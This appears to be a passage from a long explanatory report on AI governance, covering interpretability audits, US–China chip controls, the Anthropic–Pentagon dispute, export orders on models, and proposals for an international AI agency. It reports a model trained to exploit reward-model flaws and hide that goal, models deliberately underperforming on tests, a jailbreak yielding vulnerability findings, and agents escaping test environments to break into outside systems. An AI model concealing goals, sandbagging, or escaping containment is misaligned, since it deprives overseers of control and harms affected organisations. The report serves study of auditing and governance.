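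*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access. This access carries less risk than deeper access, works on any kind of model, and lets an auditor repeat queries easily. The paper also argues that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but that is no longer a safe assumption for models that can recognize a test.

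### Features in a commercial model

By May 2024, researchers had applied dictionary learning to a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used it on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the layer's activity. Some features concerned deception, flaws in computer code, and biological weapons.

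The features affected what the model did. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude described itself as the bridge. Strengthening another made it write a scam email that it would normally have refused to write. An auditor can use experiments like these to check whether a feature has been labeled correctly.

These features don't show that the model is dangerous. Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different things. A model trained on a normal amount of fiction would presumably have a feature for betrayal. The list of features was also far from complete. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did. Anthropic estimated that finding all of the model's features this way would take far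 more computation than training the model did.

### Finding a planted objective

A better test of auditing is to hide something in a model and see whether auditors can find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes one such exercise. One group trained a language model to exploit known flaws in its reward model, the automated scorer that developers use during training, and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who were not told the objective, investigated the model with behavioral tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

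*AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Those three relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. In another exercise that year, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Both results support what Casper and colleagues had argued about access.

The results of the planted-objective exercise support interpretability less clearly. Sam Marks, who worked on the exercise, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning, without looking inside the model, had turned out to be a good alternative. He took this as a sign that training data was easier to understand than he and his colleagues had realized, and that interpretability was needed less often.

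The exercise also involved very few teams. All three that had the data succeeded, but by the formula for clean test runs, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63 percent. The auditors were looking for an objective that people had planted, which may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. *AuditBench* extends the exercise to many kinds of hidden behavior, in models trained to different degrees not to confess, so that researchers can compare auditing tools.

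### Doubts about dictionary learning

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method, a linear probe, at detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. These included requests disguised with tricks that had not appeared in the training examples. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and flags the request if the total is high enough. The researchers set the weights using about 4,000 labeled examples.

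The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap with the probe. The team had expected the features to have an advantage here. After these results, it made autoencoder research a lower priority, though it still found autoencoders useful for spotting flaws in a dataset.

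Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods did as well as autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising. Because there is no list of a language model's true features to check against, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. Artificial data may differ from the data inside a language model, but an auditor who hopes to check every feature for signs of danger needs a method that recovers far more of the features in a test like this.

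Marks argued that the DeepMind experiment was a poor test of the feature list's quality, because even a perfect list might not beat a linear probe at this task. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the result was only one of several reasons for the change. Other attempts had also failed, and the few successes seemed to him niche and contrived. He argued that if autoencoders were as useful as people had hoped, it should not have been so hard to find a task where they beat other methods.

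Anthropic remained more ambitious. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. That December, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and would work on narrower problems where it could measure whether a method helped.

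### Internal evidence about a model's behavior in tests

One of Nanda's examples was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet. Researchers can look for a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to recognizing a test, weaken it through activation steering, and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic found that simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

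An auditor could use that result without a complete explanation of the model. If the model behaves well in a test but badly after the auditor weakens the signal, its good behavior probably depended on recognizing the test. Weakening the signal may also disturb other things, so the auditor should weaken unrelated directions for comparison.

System cards could report the size of this effect, which is the estimate that cheema found missing from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

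### Whether interpretability can certify safety

People who hope to certify models by examining their internals want a guarantee that passing tests can't provide. Casper and colleagues argue that someone who thoroughly understood a model's computations could predict its behavior for whole classes of input, including untested ones. The most ambitious version is "enumerative safety", in which researchers list everything a model represents and check that nothing on the list is dangerous.

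So far the evidence is against that plan. The lists are incomplete and expensive to produce, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small show that a behavior can survive after researchers remove the mechanism that seemed to explain it. Smith and colleagues are not even sure that a model has a definite set of true concepts to list. Researchers may find a better method than sparse autoencoders, but they would also need a convincing way to show that it had missed nothing important.

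Marks never thought auditors needed a complete list. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful. He sees the most promise where auditors can't collect the examples an ordinary test needs. For instance, a model that tells people what is true and a model that tells them what they already believe give the same answers whenever the people are right, and it may be hard to find enough cases where an auditor knows the people are wrong. Another researcher in the discussion doubted this would often be a problem, since people could put the effort they now spend on interpretability into collecting better examples.

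In Google DeepMind's safety plan, certification is based on a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the developer has reduced the risks to an appropriate level. For a model that might have bad aims, the plan discusses arguing either that the model is unable to cause serious harm or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. Evidence from inside the model could strengthen either argument, but neither requires reading the model's aims from its weights.

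Klein worried about "audit-washing", people assuming that a model is fine because it has been audited. He had talked to some of the auditors and was far from convinced that anyone understood the models well enough. A law that required proof of safety from a model's internals would probably still keep every major model off the market, as Klein's would have in 2023. Legislators could more reasonably require developers to give auditors secure access to the model and its training data, and auditors to publish what access they had. In the exercise with the planted objective, the only team that failed was the one without access to the data.

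## Advising on China and national security

Congressional staffers asked in 2023 how to regulate AI without losing to China, according to Orpheus and hath. They assumed that rules would slow American developers and that Chinese developers were close enough to benefit. To check this, an adviser had to know how good Chinese models were and what Chinese regulators already required, which meant reading Chinese. The adviser also had to estimate how many advanced chips Chinese companies could get, know some export-control law, and judge how Beijing would respond.

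In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 2 June 2023, while Orpheus was in Washington, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that regulation would not make the United States lose its lead. They put Chinese language models two or three years behind the best American ones, and noted that Chinese developers relied on American research and chips and had to satisfy government censors. China's internet regulator had published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April, the same day that the NTIA asked the American public for ideas.

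### Who knew about China

The AI safety field was better prepared to advise on China and national security than to do most of the other work governments wanted from it. Jeffrey Ding published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study of China's national AI strategy, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018. He also started a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. In 2019 Jason Matheny founded CSET, the Georgetown research center, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its staff translated Chinese policy documents and studied the supply chain for advanced chips.

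Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then ran IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He served on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018 and which recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in its 2021 final report. He then worked in the White House, and took over RAND in July 2022. Two of his former CSET colleagues, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, were on the White House staff when the Commerce Department imposed broad controls on chip exports to China that October. The government gave mostly military reasons for the controls, so they were not an AI safety policy. But people with ties to the field were already working on AI and China inside the government before ChatGPT came out.

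The field had very few China specialists. Hilton estimated that about a hundred people worldwide worked on AI governance but didn't count China specialists separately, and nobody seems to have published a count. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had been encouraging readers to specialize in China since 2018 because it thought too few people combined that knowledge with an interest in catastrophic risk. Hardly any groups followed safety research inside China. One that did, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, published its first *State of AI Safety in China* in October 2023, after Schumer's forums had begun. A Senate committee could find a China expert that year, but an advocate visiting 50 offices probably couldn't bring one along.

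### The chip controls of October 2022

The October 2022 rule shows how technical the advice had to be. Commerce required a license to sell China any chip that passed two thresholds. One was the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes per second. The other was processing power, set at 4,800 and calculated as

processing power = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

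Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. It needed a license because it met both the performance and connection-speed thresholds. Nvidia reduced the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second, which removed the license requirement, and sold the resulting chip in China as the A800. Commerce closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test, but by then Chinese companies had had a year to buy chips that were nearly as good for training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained one of its best-known models on the H800, a similar chip with a reduced connection speed.

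China responded in July 2023 by announcing that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips, would require licenses. Few non-specialists had followed any of this. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) says the October controls drew "remarkably little media attention" because AI still interested mainly researchers and policy analysts.

### Whether regulation would hand China the lead

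In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws also cited competition with China in 2025, saying that a patchwork of rules would hold American companies back. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

Part of the argument has held up. Toner, Xiao and Ding's estimate of a two- or three-year gap was out of date by January 2025, when DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. But the gap narrowed while the United States had no licensing law for AI developers, so strict American regulation can't explain the change. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. If he was right, export controls mattered more to the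 race than any domestic rules the staffers were considering. In August 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* still credited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a clear lead.

China regulated its own developers, contrary to the claim that it would leave them alone. Rules that took effect in August 2023 required companies offering chatbots that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment. In early 2024, a Chinese standards committee set a pass mark, which Western officials still lacked. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

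The committee's list of 31 risks is mostly about content, such as threats to state power and discrimination, so a model could pass a test based on it and still help someone build a weapon. Chinese regulators also exempted research and models not offered to the public, apparently because they too were afraid of falling behind. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments. An adviser could have accurately told a staffer that China regulates AI heavily, but mostly for reasons other than preventing dangers such as weapons development.

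### Clearances and weapons knowledge

Officials asked some questions whose answers most AI safety researchers were not allowed to know. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is restricted from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. If a chatbot gave a plausible bomb design to a tester without a security clearance, the tester couldn't check it against real designs and might break the law by passing it on.

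Even Americans need a government agency or an approved contractor to sponsor them for a security clearance, and the process often takes months. Foreigners are mostly ineligible, which excluded much of the AI safety field, since it has large centers in Britain. The practical solution was to have people who already had clearances test the model. From April 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, tested Anthropic's Claude in a classified setting.

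Biology is more open, and the trials at RAND and OpenAI relied on experts who could work from published science. But some of the best evidence about what stops an attacker comes from intelligence on past weapons programs, so people without clearances could design a good experiment and still test the wrong step.

### Stolen models

Chip controls achieve less if a foreign government can steal the trained model. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives, and a thief who copies them gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. Muehlhauser's list of twelve ideas in April 2023 included security requirements for frontier models, but no one had yet spelled out how secure a developer should be. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, later did so. It identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker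 it should stop.

| Security level | Attacker the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

An official worried about China needs AI developers to reach security level 4 or 5. Nevo and colleagues thought that stopping the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years. When Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop most non-state attackers, but explicitly not state programs that specifically targeted the company.

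Even perfect security for a model's weights would not stop a rival from copying the model through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models.

### What security agencies want

In a 2023 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Ezra Klein whether the national security establishment would step in once AI models were clearly useful to terrorists or armies. Klein expected it to, but doubted that it would want to regulate them. He thought it might prefer to "have the most of it and control it", as countries had done with nuclear weapons. In his view, national security "tends to think in terms of dominance over others" and much less about general risk to the population. Wiblin pointed out that security agencies are also used to keeping dangerous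 biological weapons away from people inside the country. Agencies do both, so an adviser had to guess which they would put first with AI.

Matheny and CSET's staff could have told the field a lot about China and national security, but most advocates had no such background. Orpheus was trying to understand the CIA and other intelligence agencies by reading *The Devil's Chessboard*, a book about Allen Dulles, who left the CIA in 1961.

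### A company refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both men announced their orders on social media, and neither cited any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) told government contractors the following week in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*.

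The Pentagon made two designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts (Anthropic, 2026). A judge in San Francisco blocked one in March, while the federal appeals court in Washington left the other in force in April. According to MeriTalk, this meant that Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude only in work unrelated to the Pentagon.

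The final rulings split the same way. In August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing the department's views on AI, the Associated Press (2026) reported. She accepted that the department could choose its AI supplier, but found that it had gone much further. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The rulings may have differed partly because the statute Lin considered covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

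According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation overseas. The judges found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential and was not punishing Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. They left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

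The military has a real concern, because a commander can't rely on software that may refuse an order halfway through an operation. But under the ruling, a safeguard against misuse can count as evidence that its developer is a security risk. In Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic's lawyers warn that other firms could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins, 2026) listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

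### An export order for a chatbot

The government used a different security law against Anthropic in June. The company had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

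*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a single company immediately and without public comment. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Chips are physical goods that cross a border, but it is much less clear that a chatbot's answer is an export. Under Commerce's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable's users don't receive the technology, because they send a prompt, get an answer, and never see the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that users can distill the model from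 its answers. But the same rules exclude a program's machine-readable form, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from it. The department also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied its order to foreigners from every country.

In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access by foreigners, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover such access.

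Anthropic and the Trump administration also disagreed about how dangerous Fable was. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could write the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, the order denied foreigners a capability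 they could already get from a Chinese model.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad release in July. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) described a new level of government influence, with officials controlling which companies could use Anthropic's models.

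The administration had promised to win the race with China, and that goal was now an argument against its own restrictions. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory" in developing and selling models abroad. Export controls also have little effect on a model that anyone can download. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so the controls have to apply before that.

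### Whether the field had prepared for this

People in the field had asked for much of this power. Muehlhauser's 2023 list included licensing. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein noted that Amodei also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. He got neither the outside assessors nor the protection.

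Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government and disclaimed any intention to create a license. Adam Conner argued in an article for the Center for American Progress that the export order turned the framework into licensing in practice, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it.

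Lawyers had expected the courts to prevent this. Just Security argued after the June order that judges would immediately stop a permitting process that had no plausible basis in statute. The Commerce Department avoided that objection by invoking export law, and a company that has lost its newest product can't easily wait for a judge to decide whether the law applies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, made a more accurate prediction when it warned that any regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power".

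The field's drafters had concentrated on the opposite danger, that a regulator would be too weak to stop a company in a hurry. The deadlines and appeals in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill would have helped Anthropic, but a president could have used the bill's emergency powers against a developer he disliked. The FRONTIER Act would limit such powers much more tightly, but its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, after the controls on Anthropic had ended.

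In June, Commerce officials also lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak (a method of getting around a model's safeguards) has to be before a government acts. Anthropic, whose model Commerce was judging, has been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others since the order. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique would have scored low on the first measure.

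## Creating an international AI agency

In June 2026 the Commerce Department could cut every foreigner off from an American model with a single letter, but it has no such power over a model trained in China. People who thought frontier models were dangerous wherever they came from therefore wanted an international body. In 2023 the example they had in mind was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. To set up a similar agency for AI, diplomats needed a design that specified who would belong, what the agency could order, and how it would catch a country that cheated.

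### Designs before ChatGPT

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, revised their 2018 plan for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. They compared a strict treaty body with a loose forum on six design choices, such as whether the rules should bind members and who should control information. AI seemed to call for a strict body, because violations would be hard to detect and a country could gain a lot by cheating. But they judged that governments would not agree to one yet, so they proposed starting with a forum in a neutral country, where governments, companies and academics would write non-binding standards. They left the forum's precise purpose, its membership, the subjects it would regulate and any enforcement for later.

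In *A Proposal for International AI Governance*, Kemp, Cihon and colleagues (2019) gave the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation several options for a new international AI body. It could be a UN agency like the World Health Organization, a separate organization like the World Trade Organization, or a smaller office under the General Assembly. It might coordinate existing treaties, report on the state of AI every three years, or run a UN laboratory that built AI in the public interest. Kemp and colleagues suggested giving votes to other groups as well as states, as the International Labour Organization does. They did not propose inspection rights or a way to verify countries' claims. The panel published its own report that June, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), which offers three possible architectures for digital cooperation in general.

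A year later, three of the researchers behind that submission asked whether there should be one central body at all. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compared the history of other international regimes. A central body has more political weight and saves governments from attending many overlapping forums, but it can be slow and hard to change, and strict rules tend to deter countries from joining. The researchers thought a badly designed central body could be worse than none, and advised monitoring existing efforts for now. This was reasonable advice in 2020, but it meant that some of the people best placed to draft a charter had recommended waiting.

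The most thorough plan for controlling a dangerous technology dates from 1946, when the Acheson-Lilienthal report, written by an American committee, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant run by a country would then be a violation, which is much easier to detect than the misuse of a permitted plant. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan as relying more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, and therefore on Soviet cooperation. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations, added swift penalties that no country could veto.

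Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit intrusive inspectors in return for a promise that the United States would eventually give up its atomic bombs. The LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* calls this a "pinky promise". The two sides haggled until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, looked for lessons in this episode. They found that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government may endorse a plan because it expects a rival to refuse and take the blame. The paper is a history and does not offer a charter for AI. None of the other three papers described what an inspector would look at inside a data center.

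### The rush of 2023

On 22 May 2023, six days after Altman testified in the Senate, he and his fellow OpenAI leaders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. By superintelligence they meant AI far more capable than people. The agency would cover projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. On 12 June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters that he favored an AI agency inspired by the atomic one, but that only member states could create it.

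Scholars had little to offer governments. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from May 2023, notes that political scientists had studied the uses of AI more than the emerging system of global rules. Several groups then quickly wrote proposals. In July, Lewis Ho and colleagues compared four possible institutions: a panel to build scientific consensus, an organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint safety laboratory. In August, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organization that, like aviation authorities, would certify countries instead of companies. Its members would refuse to trade in AI products with countries that failed certification.

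Trager's group had found a plausible way to enforce rules without sending inspectors to every company. But the certifiers would have needed a standard to certify against, and nobody had written one. That September, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the literature on international AI institutions and sorted it into seven models, which suggests that researchers were far from agreeing on a single model.

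Muehlhauser, whose list of policy ideas covered only the United States, remarked that he had seen no proposal for global governance that was both feasible and effective. Governments could have set up Erdélyi and Goldsmith's forum at once, but it could not have stopped anyone. The inspectorate that OpenAI's leaders proposed might have been able to, but they had described it in only a few sentences.

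### What atomic inspectors do

The IAEA opened in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch had wanted. Most of its inspections are now based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. The treaty allowed the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them, but they promised to pursue disarmament. Every other member gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and got access to civilian nuclear technology in return. To show that they are keeping this commitment, the countries without weapons accept safeguards, the agency's system of checks.

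A country first declares all its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors then do something close to bookkeeping. For each plant they calculate

missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 60 should have 90. If inspectors find only 82, 8 kilograms are missing, which the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Measurements are never exact, and in a plant that handles several tonnes a year, an error of 1 percent comes to tens of kilograms. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers and install cameras.

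Bookkeeping can't reveal a plant that a country never declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, partly at sites they had been visiting. The agency responded with an optional additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take dust and soil samples. The agency cannot punish a country itself, but its board can report one to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

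| Part of the nuclear system | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Material that inspectors can weigh | Inspectors could count advanced chips, but a thief can copy a model's weights without leaving a gap in the books |
| Declared plants | Large data centers are easy to see, but the same building can train a frontier model or run ordinary web services |
| An agreed danger level, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium | No agreed test score |
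| Civilian technology in return for giving up weapons | The civilian product and the dangerous one can be the same model |
| Referral to the Security Council | The United States and China, which lead in AI, both have vetoes |

The nuclear bargain is the hardest part to copy. A country can run nuclear power stations without owning a bomb, so it loses little economically by signing. A country that agreed not to train frontier AI models would give up the product itself and depend on foreigners for it. After Commerce cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within hours, other governments had good reason to doubt that this supply would be reliable.

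### Chips and uranium

In his 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ezra Klein further objected that AI was a consumer technology, that it had no bottleneck like uranium, and that efforts to control AI had nothing like the credible threat behind nuclear control.

The large number of AI consumers matters less than it seems. Hundreds of millions of people used chatbots, but inspectors would have had no reason to visit them, because only a handful of companies trained frontier models. Widespread use does make an agency's work politically harder, since voters who rely on a product will notice if the agency delays the next version.

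Klein was probably wrong about the manufacturing bottleneck. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Uranium, by comparison, is mined in over a dozen countries. An agency could in principle track chips from the factory, though tracking the millions already sold would be harder. But the companies in this bottleneck belong to the United States and its allies, who already use it to restrict sales to China. Chinese officials could easily see an agency built on chip tracking as an extension of those export controls. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy doubts that anyone can control the technology's spread, so he considers an IAEA for AI unlikely, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

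Klein's point about the threat has held up best. States have to fear the technology, and a state that cheats has to fear the others. In 1946 everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An excerpt in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not do such visible harm before governments try to control them. It also says that radical proposals can become official policy when there is a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. Both conditions arguably existed by 2026, but no AI system had caused destruction like that of the atomic bombings.

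### What governments built instead

Governments chose bodies that study and discuss AI safety. The safety institutes founded around the Bletchley summit formed a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were nine countries and the European Union, but not China. In their first joint exercise, members tested the same open model and found that small differences in method could change the results. An agency would have needed to do this work before it could compare models from different countries. But the network has no right to test a model if its developer withholds it.

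Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* does much of what Kemp and colleagues had imagined an intergovernmental panel doing. Experts nominated by about 30 governments advise on it, and it summarizes the evidence without recommending policies. Its writers have to rely on published research and whatever companies choose to disclose.

UN Secretary-General Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts in October 2023. They considered an international AI agency but decided in their final report of September 2024 not to recommend one yet. They wrote that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. For the time being they proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both of which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for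 AI* (2026) reports Guterres's description of the two, in which the dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence.

The American government objected even to moves in this direction. At the Security Council in September 2025, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The next day, the UN held the first session of the dialogue, where delegates discussed social, economic and scientific questions but not military ones.

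### A treaty with nothing left blank

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest nonprofits, published a draft agreement with notes explaining the reasons for each article. The earlier papers had not included such a draft. The researchers wanted to stop anyone from building superintelligence until someone knew how to do it safely.

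Their draft answers the questions that Erdélyi and Goldsmith had postponed. A coalition led by the United States and China would join first and press other countries to follow, so the agreement could begin without every country's consent. Members would accept limits on the size of training runs and a ban on certain kinds of research. A new technical body would track advanced chips and verify what members used them for. The draft also provides for action against any country, member or not, that pursues superintelligence.

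The proposal assumed that the two governments would not trust each other, so much of its text deals with verification. It drew on the lesson of Baruch, who had asked the Soviet Union to open itself to inspection before getting anything in return. The proposal described its scheme as technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, though advances in AI could weaken it. It also acknowledged that the political will for the scheme did not yet exist.

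### Official and company support in late 2026

Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 national statements at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

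In July, before the meeting, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The UN's scientific panel had published an account of the Hugging Face incident, but it could not send anyone to OpenAI to investigate.

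The heads of the leading companies asked the Council for less than OpenAI's leaders had called for in 2023. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Amodei came closer to the atomic model, proposing narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.

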